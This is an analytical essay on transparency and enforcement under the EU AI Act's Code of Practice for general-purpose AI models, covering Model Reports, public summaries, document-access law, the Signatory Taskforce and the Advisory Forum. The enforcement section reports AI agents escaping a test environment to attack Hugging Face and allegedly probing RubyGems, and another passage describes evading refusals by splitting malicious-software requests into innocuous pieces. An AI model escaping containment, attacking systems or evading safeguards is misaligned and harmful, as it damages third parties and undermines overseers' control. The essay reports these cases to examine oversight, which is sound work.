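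The critics want different things from the Code. Ebers thought the Chairs had imposed too many duties on companies. The European Partnership for Democracy wanted stronger protection for democracy and warned that voluntary rules must not replace enforceable ones. But Ebers and MediaLaws both ask for clearer procedures, which would help whichever side loses the next dispute over the text.

The Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards suggests that standard-setting would not necessarily be more open. The defenders' argument about speed justifies only some of the drafters' choices. The legal deadline explains why participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, but not why the consultation responses weren't published, since publishing them would have taken the Chairs little time.

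## Who can see the safety documents of an individual model?

Anyone could read the drafts of the Code, but only the AI Office automatically receives the Model Reports that providers write under it, and it receives them with almost nothing removed. The public may get a summary, but only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| Reader | Model Report | Other access |
|---|---|---|
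| AI Office | Yes, except for anything national security laws require the provider to remove | Detailed documentation on request, and the model itself for evaluations |
| Scientific panel | Not automatically | Can ask the Commission to request information from a provider |
| National authorities | Not automatically | Some incident reports, and information from the AI Office for certain investigations |
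| External evaluators | Not automatically | The model, with supporting information and time to test it |
| Companies that build on the model | No | Separate documentation of the model's capabilities and limits |
| The public | No | A summary where necessary, and whatever providers and evaluators choose to publish |

### What a Model Report contains

*Safety & Security Chapter*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, lists under Commitment 7 what a model's safety documents must contain. Under Measure 7.1, the provider must describe how it built the model, what the model can do, how people use it and how its versions differ. The provider must also explain how it intends the model to behave, including the topics on which the model should refuse instructions and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything).

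Measure 7.2 covers the decision to release the model. The provider must give "a detailed justification" for considering the systemic risks acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed for error, and state the foreseeable conditions under which it would fail. For example, a provider might consider a model's risks acceptable because the model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. That justification would fail if someone published an easy way around the refusals. The provider also describes how it reached the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it.

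Under Measure 7.3, the provider must report all test results relevant to the systemic risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests. It must also explain its "elicitation", meaning what the testers did to bring out the model's full abilities, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The report compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full capability, and describes the safeguards' limitations.

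For each relevant test, the provider includes at least five random samples of what testers entered and how the model responded. Five samples show a reader what the test was like, but they cannot confirm the score. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts. The chance that at least one of five random samples shows this is about one in twenty:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05.

Even if the model gave such help in 10% of attempts, the chance would be only about 41%. The AI Office can therefore ask for a larger sample. The provider must also include any test run that matters for understanding a risk, even if it isn't randomly selected.

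Measure 7.3 also covers how the provider protects the model from theft and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Under Measure 7.4, the provider attaches any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. If no outside evaluator tested the model, the provider must explain why the Code allowed this.

Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a new training technique that makes powerful models much cheaper to build. A competitor would learn a lot from this part of the report and from the six-month plan, so providers have a good commercial reason to keep some of a Model Report secret. That reason is much weaker for safety test results.

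Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their reports to reflect their capacity. A provider may cover several models in one report if it cannot explain how it handles one without discussing the others.

### When the report is due

Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office must have access to the report by the time the provider places the model on the market. The provider does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the provider must send an interim report with its reasons for release and any changes to the wider risks. The test results could therefore reach the AI Office three weeks after the public has started using the model.

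The provider must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for release no longer holds. Under Measure 7.6, such grounds include new capabilities, new uses, better testing methods, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. If the provider changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version. In other cases, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so.

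For its most capable models, a provider must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is similarly safe to an existing one. Each update comes with a changelog that explains what the provider changed and why. The provider must give the AI Office access to an update within five business days of approving it.

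### The AI Office and other public bodies

The AI Office can ask for more than the Model Report. Under Measure 10.1, providers must keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model's release, and give it to the Office on request. They must also be able to show how they made the main decisions in their risk assessment.

Reading these documents takes specialist staff. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 text, the Chairs of the safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They praised its existing staff but said there were too few of them and that they were always working to urgent deadlines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser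 to support model testing. The appointment adds expertise where the AI Office needs it most, though it does not meet the Chairs' request.

The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Code does not list the panel as a recipient of Model Reports. Under the AI Act, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs the information for its work and justifies the request. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. A panel member might therefore see much of the evidence on one model and none on another.

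National authorities have even less access. They mostly supervise AI systems (the finished products), while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If an authority is investigating a high-risk system and cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help under the Act. The AI Office then passes on what it considers relevant, which need not include the whole Model Report. Providers also send their serious incident reports to national authorities, where applicable.

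Under Article 78 of the Act, all these readers must protect the confidential information they receive, including trade secrets and source code. The article covers the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. The Code confirms that this duty applies to everything signatories send to the AI Office. Article 78 does not stop a company from publishing its own documents, and the Code mentions "a publicly accessible link" as one way to send a Model Report to the AI Office.

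### External evaluators

Independent evaluators can learn a great deal about a model without reading its Model Report. Under Appendix 3.5 of the final Code, a provider must have qualified outsiders evaluate its model as part of its risk assessment before release. It can skip this only if the model is similarly safe to an existing one, or if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A provider that cannot appoint anyone must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

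Evaluators must be independent of the provider, including financially. They need adequate information security and expertise in the risk they are testing for, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. The provider gives them adequate computing power, relevant information such as earlier test results, and suitable access to the model, which can include a version with few or no safeguards. It also gives them adequate time, which the Code suggests should be at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

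This access lets an evaluator find out, for instance, whether the model can break into a well-defended computer network, but it does not entitle the evaluator to see how the provider used the result when deciding whether to release the model. A provider could receive a worrying report and still release the model because it trusts its safeguards. The AI Office would see both the report and the provider's reasoning, while the evaluator might see only its own report.

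Measure 3.5 requires the provider to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model after its release. This includes access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the written reasoning the model produces before it answers. The provider selects the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria, so a university group can at least find out how to apply.

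These evaluators may publish what they find. The final Code keeps the safe harbour for those who follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. The provider's disclosure policy can delay publication by at most 30 business days (about six weeks), unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. This arrangement is the best opportunity the Code gives outsiders to produce public evidence about a particular model. Its main weakness is that the provider chooses the evaluators and decides how many are enough.

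### Companies that build on the model

A hospital software firm that builds a product on someone else's model has reason to care about that model's safety, but it has no right to the Model Report. The firm gets only the separate documentation that Article 53 requires. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code describes this documentation as "relevant information" for companies that intend to integrate the model into their systems. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*, providers generally have to answer requests for it within 14 days.

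OpenAI's customer guidance offers a form for requesting this documentation, meant for customers who need to know what the model can do and where it fails. The form gives them no right to see the company's reasons for accepting a systemic risk.

### What the public can see

Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its Safety and Security Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The drafters started with full publication and later narrowed the requirement. The final wording leaves room for disagreement about when a summary is necessary.

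A provider could argue that publication is never necessary, because the AI Office has the full report and can assess the risks itself. A researcher could reply that outsiders often find mistakes in published tests, which makes publication useful for assessing almost any serious risk. The measure doesn't settle this or specify who decides, so the provider makes the first judgment. The AI Office can disagree when it checks whether the signatory is following the Code. The provider's argument would leave the measure with almost no effect, so the researcher's is closer to the measure's apparent purpose, although "necessary" is a stricter standard than "useful".

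When a provider has to publish a summary of its Model Report, the summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. It need not include the detailed justification for release or the random samples from the tests. The provider can also remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Measure 10.2 sets no deadline, so a summary could appear weeks after the model.

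#### Models judged similarly safe

If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, its provider still has to write a Model Report but does not have to publish a summary of it. The provider also does not have to get an outside evaluation before release, give evaluators access after release, or make the six-monthly updates.

The reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must have been on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published, or have been through the full risk assessment, with its Model Report in the AI Office's hands. Second, the provider must know enough about it to make the comparison, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

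The provider then makes three comparisons for each systemic risk:

1. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. The new model's scores on simple tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. There must be no known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

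The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the provider has already assessed in full, because repeating every test would cost a lot and reveal little. It is harder to defend when the reference model was on the market before the chapter came out, because that model need not have gone through the Code's risk assessment.

The differences could also add up, because a model that qualifies for the exemption can itself serve as a reference model once its own risk assessment is complete. The tenth model in such a series might be clearly more capable than the first, even if each was only slightly more capable than the last. The required safety margin and the check for other reasons for concern should limit this, but both depend on the provider's judgment.

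The provider must justify its use of the exemption in the Model Report, which the public cannot read. So if a provider releases a model without a summary, outsiders can't tell whether it used the exemption, decided that publication was unnecessary, or ignored the rule.

### Could a citizen request a Model Report?

A resident of Berlin could request a Model Report under the access-to-documents law that Robert Gorwa used, but the request would probably fail, at least for the full text. The law has exceptions that protect commercial interests, the purpose of inspections and investigations, and public security. No public interest can override the public security exception, which could well cover a description of how to get past a model's safeguards.

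For some categories of documents, the EU courts let the Commission presume that disclosure would cause harm, without showing this for the particular document requested. The applicant then has to rebut the presumption without having seen the document. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* explains that the Commission wrote a list of such categories into its internal rules in December 2024. The campaign group objects in particular to including procedures under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's laws on large technology platforms, because no court had established a presumption for either.

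Privacy International does not mention the AI Act among the listed procedures, but the Commission might still refuse access to a Model Report by analogy. According to the group, the Commission's internal guidance describes a practice of refusing access without an individual assessment for some types of investigation, even where the courts have "not (yet)" recognised a presumption. The guidance limits this practice to ongoing investigations.

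The Commission could make a reasonable legal argument for treating Model Reports the same way. The Court of Justice accepted a presumption for state aid files partly because the state aid rules gave outsiders no right to inspect them. The AI Act gives outsiders no such right either, and Article 78 protects the same kind of business information. But the comparison is weaker because providers send a Model Report for every covered model, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. Most Model Reports therefore seem closer to a regulated company's routine paperwork than to an investigation file.

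The Commission could withhold the entire report if a presumption applies. Otherwise, it would have to consider releasing the harmless parts, such as the name of an outside evaluator or a test result the company has already made public. Privacy International received none of the merger documents it requested in 2024, even though they included its own correspondence with the Commission. The European Ombudsman has since opened an inquiry into two of the Commission's practices in merger cases.

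The wording of the Code is a further obstacle, because it requires providers to give the AI Office "access" to the Model Report. The right of access covers only documents the Commission holds, and Privacy International says the 2024 rules narrowed what counts as one. If officials read a report on the provider's own server without saving a copy, the Commission could argue that it doesn't hold the report. However, the Commission has published a guide for providers on submitting their systemic-risk documents, which suggests that it expects to receive copies.

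No court appears to have ruled on a request for a Model Report. A narrow request, such as one for the part explaining why no outside evaluator tested a model, would have a better chance than a request for the full text.

### What providers have published

The European Commission's page on the Code lists the signatories but does not link to their Model Report summaries, so readers have to search for them company by company. The Code also does not require providers to label these summaries. A system card from Anthropic or Google may contain everything Measure 10.2 requires without being identified as a Model Report summary.

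OpenAI has explicitly identified one of its two summaries. On 28 May 2026, almost ten months after providers' duties began, it announced its new *Frontier Governance Framework* in a post (OpenAI, 2026). In that document, OpenAI describes it as the "publicly available summary" of the company's Safety and Security Framework. It also serves as the framework that California's law on frontier AI requires.

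OpenAI is less clear about individual models. It says it records the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report and "also" publishes details in system cards or other reporting when a model launches, which suggests that the Model Report and the system card are separate documents. But it also says that Model Reports are called "Transparency Reports" under the California law, which requires companies to publish those reports. OpenAI probably means that the two reports serve a similar purpose, because the California reports need only summarise the company's risk assessments. If they were the same document, OpenAI would have to publish its Model Reports.

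OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, two days before enforcement began, cites the company's system cards, governance documents and work with outside testers as support for the Code. It mentions "model reporting" among the things the company's frameworks cover, but does not mention or link to a published Model Report.

No provider appears to have published a Model Report in full. This is tentative, because there is no public register of the reports and a company could post one under another name.

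#### What an outsider can learn from a summary

Even a summary can reveal possible gaps. The Code requires providers to define measurable risk tiers for each of its four named systemic risks, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's public document describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It describes none for the fourth risk, harmful manipulation, and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

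OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. That may be right, but the Code still requires tiers for this risk. OpenAI also says it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks, while the Code requires such an estimate for every systemic risk a provider identifies. The full Safety and Security Framework may fill these gaps, but only the AI Office can check. A journalist can still use the public summary to see which gaps to ask about.

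The rule on updates also differs slightly. Under the Code, a provider can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed. Under OpenAI's version, the test is only whether capabilities have "materially" changed. A model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable might therefore need an update under the Code's rule but not under OpenAI's. OpenAI does list other reasons for updating a report, such as a serious incident, so the difference may matter little in practice.

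### Enforcement since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office depended largely on providers' cooperation. It can now request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The maximum fine for model providers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

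Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a provider has to keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. It can request access to the model for this evaluation, including its source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

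#### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Henna Virkkunen had confirmed the requests to Euractiv by 26 August (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She posted about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, which may explain the later date.

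One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Some recipients develop the world's most advanced models, but the Commission did not name them. A signatory's Model Report should already cover its security and its use of outside evaluators, so the AI Office may have wanted more detail, or answers from providers that have not signed the Code. A formal request also strengthens the Office's legal position, because a company can be fined for a misleading reply.

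The other set of requests covered copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, these went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) instead gives more than 30 as the total number of recipients for both sets. Unlike a missing training summary, which anyone could have noticed, a missing Model Report can be noticed only by the AI Office.

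It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a simple request under the rules for AI systems, although they can be fined for a misleading answer, but requests to model providers under Article 91 are compulsory. The title may therefore not mean that answering was optional.

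#### Incidents that outsiders discovered

Two incidents at OpenAI show how much depends on what companies choose to report. In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. It filed no official report about its agents targeting RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the lack of a report in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* in September.

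Independent security researchers had made the RubyGems incident public and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw, among other things. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. OpenAI may not have broken the reporting rule, because the Act requires reports only of "serious incidents" and is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

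The Code's rule on updating Model Reports has a lower threshold, since it also mentions near misses. If the researchers are right, the RubyGems incident could have given OpenAI a reason to update the Model Report on the model involved, but the public cannot find out whether it did.

#### Complaints and whistleblowers

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. The Chairs had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel when they delivered the Code. They wanted it to allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights as the member states' channels, including response deadlines and clear rules on trade secrets.

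All three channels let people send information to the AI Office, but none gives them access to a Model Report. An engineer who helped write one can use the whistleblower tool to report that it leaves out a failed test. A member of the public who suspects the same thing has to base a complaint on the system card, the published summary if there is one, and anything independent evaluators have released.

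## Who decides what the Code means once it is in force?

Suppose a provider leaves a failed test out of a Model Report because it considers the test irrelevant. Whether that breaks the Code depends on what "relevant" means. The final text has many other words that are open to interpretation, such as an "adequate" number of evaluators and a "reasonable" amount of time. The provider interprets them first, when it writes its documents, and the AI Office later decides whether to accept that interpretation. Only the EU courts can interpret the AI Act with binding effect, but a case can take years, so for now the AI Office's view matters most.

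Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. This is slightly overstated, because a Model Report must justify the release and explain the tests. But two reports can meet these requirements and still be hard to compare.

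GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes this problem for biological risks. Providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they test whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. If one company compares its model's help with that of an internet search, and another compares it with that of last year's model, both could report a "small" increase in risk and mean different things.

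Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them, and GovAI, a research organisation, makes nine recommendations. Anyone can publish advice like this, but the AI Office doesn't have to answer it, and signatories have a more direct route to the Office.

### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the Code. The Taskforce dates from 30 January 2026, and the European Commission says its purpose is to apply the Code coherently. The Commission publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members in the Vademecum. The rules let members comment on the AI Office's guidance and allow the Taskforce to hear outsiders. A biosecurity laboratory or a writers' association could therefore address the Taskforce, but only as a guest.

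The Taskforce is useful because, without it, more than twenty companies could each interpret a measure in their own way and learn only during an investigation that the AI Office disagreed. The companies also know which interpretations would be unworkable. But no member is responsible for representing people whom a model might harm. A company that already pays for thorough testing may want its competitors to do the same, but it has little commercial reason to ask for more to be published.

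Meta gave up a place in the Taskforce by refusing to sign the Code, but the AI Office may still assess the company by its competitors' interpretation of the Code.

### The meeting of 17 July 2026

The Taskforce held its fourth meeting 16 days before the Commission could begin issuing fines. Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, dates the AI Office's public account of the meeting to 3 August. This was more open than the handling of the provider workshops during the drafting, when participants apparently never received the promised minutes.

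*Dispatch from Brussels* (Maiziere, 2026) summarises the account for members of techUK, a British industry association. It gives the AI Office's positions but attributes no argument to a particular company, so outsiders cannot learn from it who pressed for what.

#### Monitoring after release

Part of the discussion was about Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring a model after its release. The AI Office explained that providers can include an analysis of how people use the model and how it behaves in use. It regards this evidence as useful at several stages of the risk assessment, but not as a substitute for testing before release.

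For example, a model may refuse to write malicious software in tests, while usage records show people getting the same software by asking for it in harmless-looking pieces. A provider that relied only on the tests would wrongly think its safeguard worked.

This reading also raises the question of how closely a company should examine its users' conversations. Privacy organisations would have views on that, but neither Maiziere nor CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* mentions any outside speaker at the meeting.

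#### Marginal-risk clauses

The Taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in Safety and Security Frameworks, which let a provider weigh its own model's risk against the risk that other companies' models already pose. Suppose a provider has promised not to release a model that could help an untrained person make a biological weapon unless the model has strong safeguards. If a competitor then releases such a model with weak safeguards, the provider could argue that its own release would now add little danger, because anyone who wants that help can already get it.

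This argument has some merit, since withholding a model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But it holds only if the competitor's model stays available. If the Commission has that model withdrawn, the risk from the provider's own model is no longer marginal. The provider also has to judge how dangerous the competitor's model is without being able to read its Model Report. Two companies with such clauses could cite each other's latest releases as reasons to lower their standards.

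The AI Office told signatories that they could rely on a marginal-risk clause only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate safeguards on evidence and procedure. Maiziere warns techUK's members that this makes the clause considerably narrower than some descriptions suggest. Neither his account nor CADE's explains what would count as exceptional, or how a provider would prove that a competitor's model was unsafe, so an outsider could not yet apply the AI Office's position to a real case.

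This clarification was substantive. Under Commitment 4, each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and uses them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. A marginal-risk clause can reverse that decision. The question of when one company's recklessness may excuse another's affects the public at least as much as the signatories, and participants in the Plenary would have had plenty to say about it.

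#### Information for rightsholders

The copyright discussion concerned a duty that signatories owe to people outside the Taskforce. Under Measure 1.3(4), signatories must publish information about their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training, and explain how these crawlers treat robots.txt, the file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website. They must also notify affected rightsholders automatically when this information changes. Authors and publishers are best placed to judge whether such notices are usable, but they are not members of the Taskforce.

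### Guidelines, studies and private contacts

The Commission also interprets the rules without the Taskforce. Its guidelines on general-purpose models explain key concepts, such as when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. Before issuing them, the Commission held a month-long public consultation in spring 2025, so civil society could comment in writing, as it could on the drafts of the Code. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they show companies how the Commission intends to apply the Act.

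The Commission's AI Act Service Desk provides shorter guidance by answering questions about the law. According to Maiziere, it published its view of AI agents in August 2026, concluding that they are not a separate legal category because the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. Three months later, the AI Office invited members of the new Advisory Forum to discuss agents as a possible subject for their advice. The members may influence later guidance, but the Commission had already published its basic classification.

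The European Commission also publishes expert studies on particular parts of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), dated 28 October, is about Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires the provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company has to decide, for instance, whether the manager who owns a model's risks may also assure the board that those risks are under control.

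The study interprets the commitment from its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. It also applies the general principles of EU law of proportionality and *effet utile*, which favours readings that give a rule practical effect. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and sets priorities for providers. It adds a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

A study cannot amend the Code, but a checklist that the Commission has published could have a lot of influence in practice. A cautious company has good reason to satisfy every item, and an official can compare the company's Safety and Security Framework with the list. The Commission's description of the method mentions legal analysis and practice in other industries, but no consultation.

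Interpretation of the Code is least visible when the AI Office deals with one provider at a time. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". He adds that the first formal requests for information showed how much preparation the Office now expects. A company can learn much from these contacts that neither its competitors nor the public can see.

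### The Advisory Forum

At this stage, civil society's formal role is in the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the European Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act. The Commission chose the Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants. According to FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, they serve two-year terms alongside five permanent members: FRA itself, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the three European standards bodies.

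According to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, 36 of the forum's 174 members, or about 21%, represent organisations registered as non-profit. The share of groups that speak for the public may be lower, because trade associations can also be non-profits. The European Partnership for Democracy put civil society's share in the drafting of the Code at 11%, but the two figures count different things. Large developers also have seats, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*.

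The Forum started late. ECNL, which promotes civil society's freedom to operate, reports that the Commission finished selecting members nine months after applications closed. Meanwhile, officials worked on guidelines for high-risk AI systems, and lawmakers negotiated the omnibus that amended the Act, without structured advice from the Forum. In April 2026, ECNL brought together more than 35 civil society organisations and researchers to urge the AI Office to set up the Forum. The Forum first met on 19 June, 140 days after the Taskforce was founded.

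Members of the AI Act Advisory Forum adopted rules of procedure only on 16 November, at their second meeting (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). They also elected two co-chairs. Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents commercial members. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office represents the other members. Her organisation had argued for stronger rules on discrimination during the drafting, and now has a recognised position from which to question the AI Office.

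At that meeting, the AI Office reported on its enforcement work, and the Forum discussed recent AI capabilities and incidents. Members then chose between two topics the Office had proposed, AI companions and AI agents. Both matter, but neither concerns how to apply the Code's safety measures.

The scientific panel deals more directly with those questions. According to the European Commission, the panel's 60 independent experts advise on evaluation methods and on which models carry systemic risk. But the Commission recruited them for their technical knowledge, not to represent the public.

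### Who will rewrite the rules?

Dastra, a compliance software company, says the Code will be reviewed at least every two years. Counting from publication, the first review would be due by July 2027. The Commission's page on the Code mentions no revision in progress. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* describes the AI Office's task as encouraging and facilitating the drafting, review and adaptation of codes. Article 56 does not require the Office to reconvene the Plenary.

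Providers would be in a strong position if the Code were revised. They already have a forum where they can compare objections, and they can withdraw their signatures if they dislike the new text. Civil society groups would probably need another call for participants before they could comment.

#### The code on AI-generated content

The AI Office has since organised a second code, on marking AI-generated content and labelling deepfakes under Article 50 of the Act. It is the best available guide to how the Office might run a revision of the first. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that independent experts again developed the text, and that the process was coordinated by the AI Office and open to several groups.

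The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, 53 days before Article 50 was due to apply, whereas the general-purpose Code came out 23 days before the rules it covers. The Commission also put the participant list and minutes online, which corrects two faults of the earlier process, but minutes of working groups cannot show whether companies also met the experts separately.

Some of the measures became weaker between drafts, as they had in the earlier Code. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* lists several that were mandatory in the December 2025 draft and optional in the final text. One was forensic detection, which, according to the final text, is not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. That is a good technical reason for the change, so the change is not evidence of successful lobbying.

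Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* reports that the labelling code also expects providers to offer detection tools to researchers, civil society and the media, among others. A journalist could use one to check a suspicious video. The general-purpose Code gives outsiders no comparable tool for checking a claim in a Model Report, because providers choose the evaluators who get special access to their models.

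#### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are meant to replace the Code eventually. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (Farrell and Emborg, 2024) describes the Code as a bridge to standards that could take three years or more. The people who write the standards will have more power than the Code's Chairs had, because only standards bring a presumption of conformity.

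Civil society is poorly placed to influence standards for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory put its share of the European AI standards committee at 9%, the most recent count found. The committee has worked mainly on high-risk AI systems, so the figure is only a rough guide to who would write a standard for general-purpose models. The committee also works by consensus, which favours organisations that can send someone to meetings for years.

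The Advisory Forum is another way to take part in standardisation, because it advises on the subject and the three standards bodies are members. Forum members can comment on the direction of the work, but their membership does not give them a place on the committee.

### Access compared with the drafting

| | During the drafting | Since the Code took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments | Three rounds, open to the whole Plenary | Where the Commission consults on guidance |
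| Meetings for companies | Provider workshops | Signatory Taskforce |
| Meetings that include civil society | The Plenary and working groups, on the Code alone | The Advisory Forum, on the whole Act |
| Records of the companies' meetings | Promised, but apparently never circulated | Published after the meeting |

Civil society is now better informed about what the AI Office discusses with companies, but has less opportunity to influence the result. In 2024, a group that objected to a proposed measure could comment before the Chairs decided what to do with it. In July 2026, the same group could read the AI Office's position on marginal-risk clauses only after the signatories had discussed it.

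Some of this difference is reasonable, because companies have to carry out the measures and a forum of a thousand people would be a poor place to work out what a monitoring system should record. This reasoning is weaker when the Taskforce discusses how much danger a provider may accept because a competitor has accepted it first. The AI Office could hear other views on that subject without new rules. It could use the existing provision for outsiders to invite a biosecurity expert, or a group that opposes clauses allowing this, before it decides what counts as "exceptional".

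## Can public input on shared rules replace scrutiny of individual models?

Even if the AI Office invited more outsiders to discuss the rules, they would still not see how a provider had applied those rules to a particular model. Perhaps they don't need to. Most people step into a lift without reading the inspection report because they trust that the law sets the load the cables must hold and that an inspector has checked them.

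Someone could argue the same way about AI models. The argument needs four premises:

1. The Code settles how safe a model has to be.
2. The people whom a model might harm had an effective voice in writing the Code.
3. Applying the Code to a model is a technical matter.
4. The AI Office can check that providers apply it correctly.

If all four claims are true, an outsider who reads a Model Report only repeats the inspector's work. Each claim can be challenged, and the weakest is that the Code settles how safe a model must be.

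### Do the rules settle how safe a model must be?

While the Chairs were still drafting the Code, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argued that defining an unacceptable level of risk "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". Under the final Code, providers make that decision.

Commitment 4 leaves the criteria for accepting systemic risk to each signatory, according to an unofficial online copy of the Code by one of the vice-chairs (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). Measure 4.1 regulates only the form of those criteria. For the four named risks, the provider must use risk tiers that are measurable and based on the model's capabilities. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also justify why its method ensures that the risks are acceptable. The Code sets no maximum level of risk that applies to every provider.

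Suppose one company sets its limit at a model that helps a biology student make a known pathogen, and another sets its limit at a model that helps an expert design a new one. Both limits are measurable and based on capabilities, so both follow the form that Measure 4.1 prescribes. Yet the second company could release a model that the first would hold back.

Providers have similar freedom in the steps around that line. The safety margin only has to be "appropriate", and the estimate of risk can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". A provider must also say whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decision to go ahead, but it could apparently just answer that it doesn't.

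CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the best defence of this arrangement. It accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but points out that they must set it in advance, so they cannot change it when a release is at stake.

She can still set it low, and the Code's timing rules are looser than this defence implies. A provider must confirm its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. It can update the document later, and Measure 1.3 does not prohibit moving a tier after the test results come in. The provider would have to explain the change in a changelog and give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days. That should deter the crudest adjustments, but only the AI Office is sure to see them.

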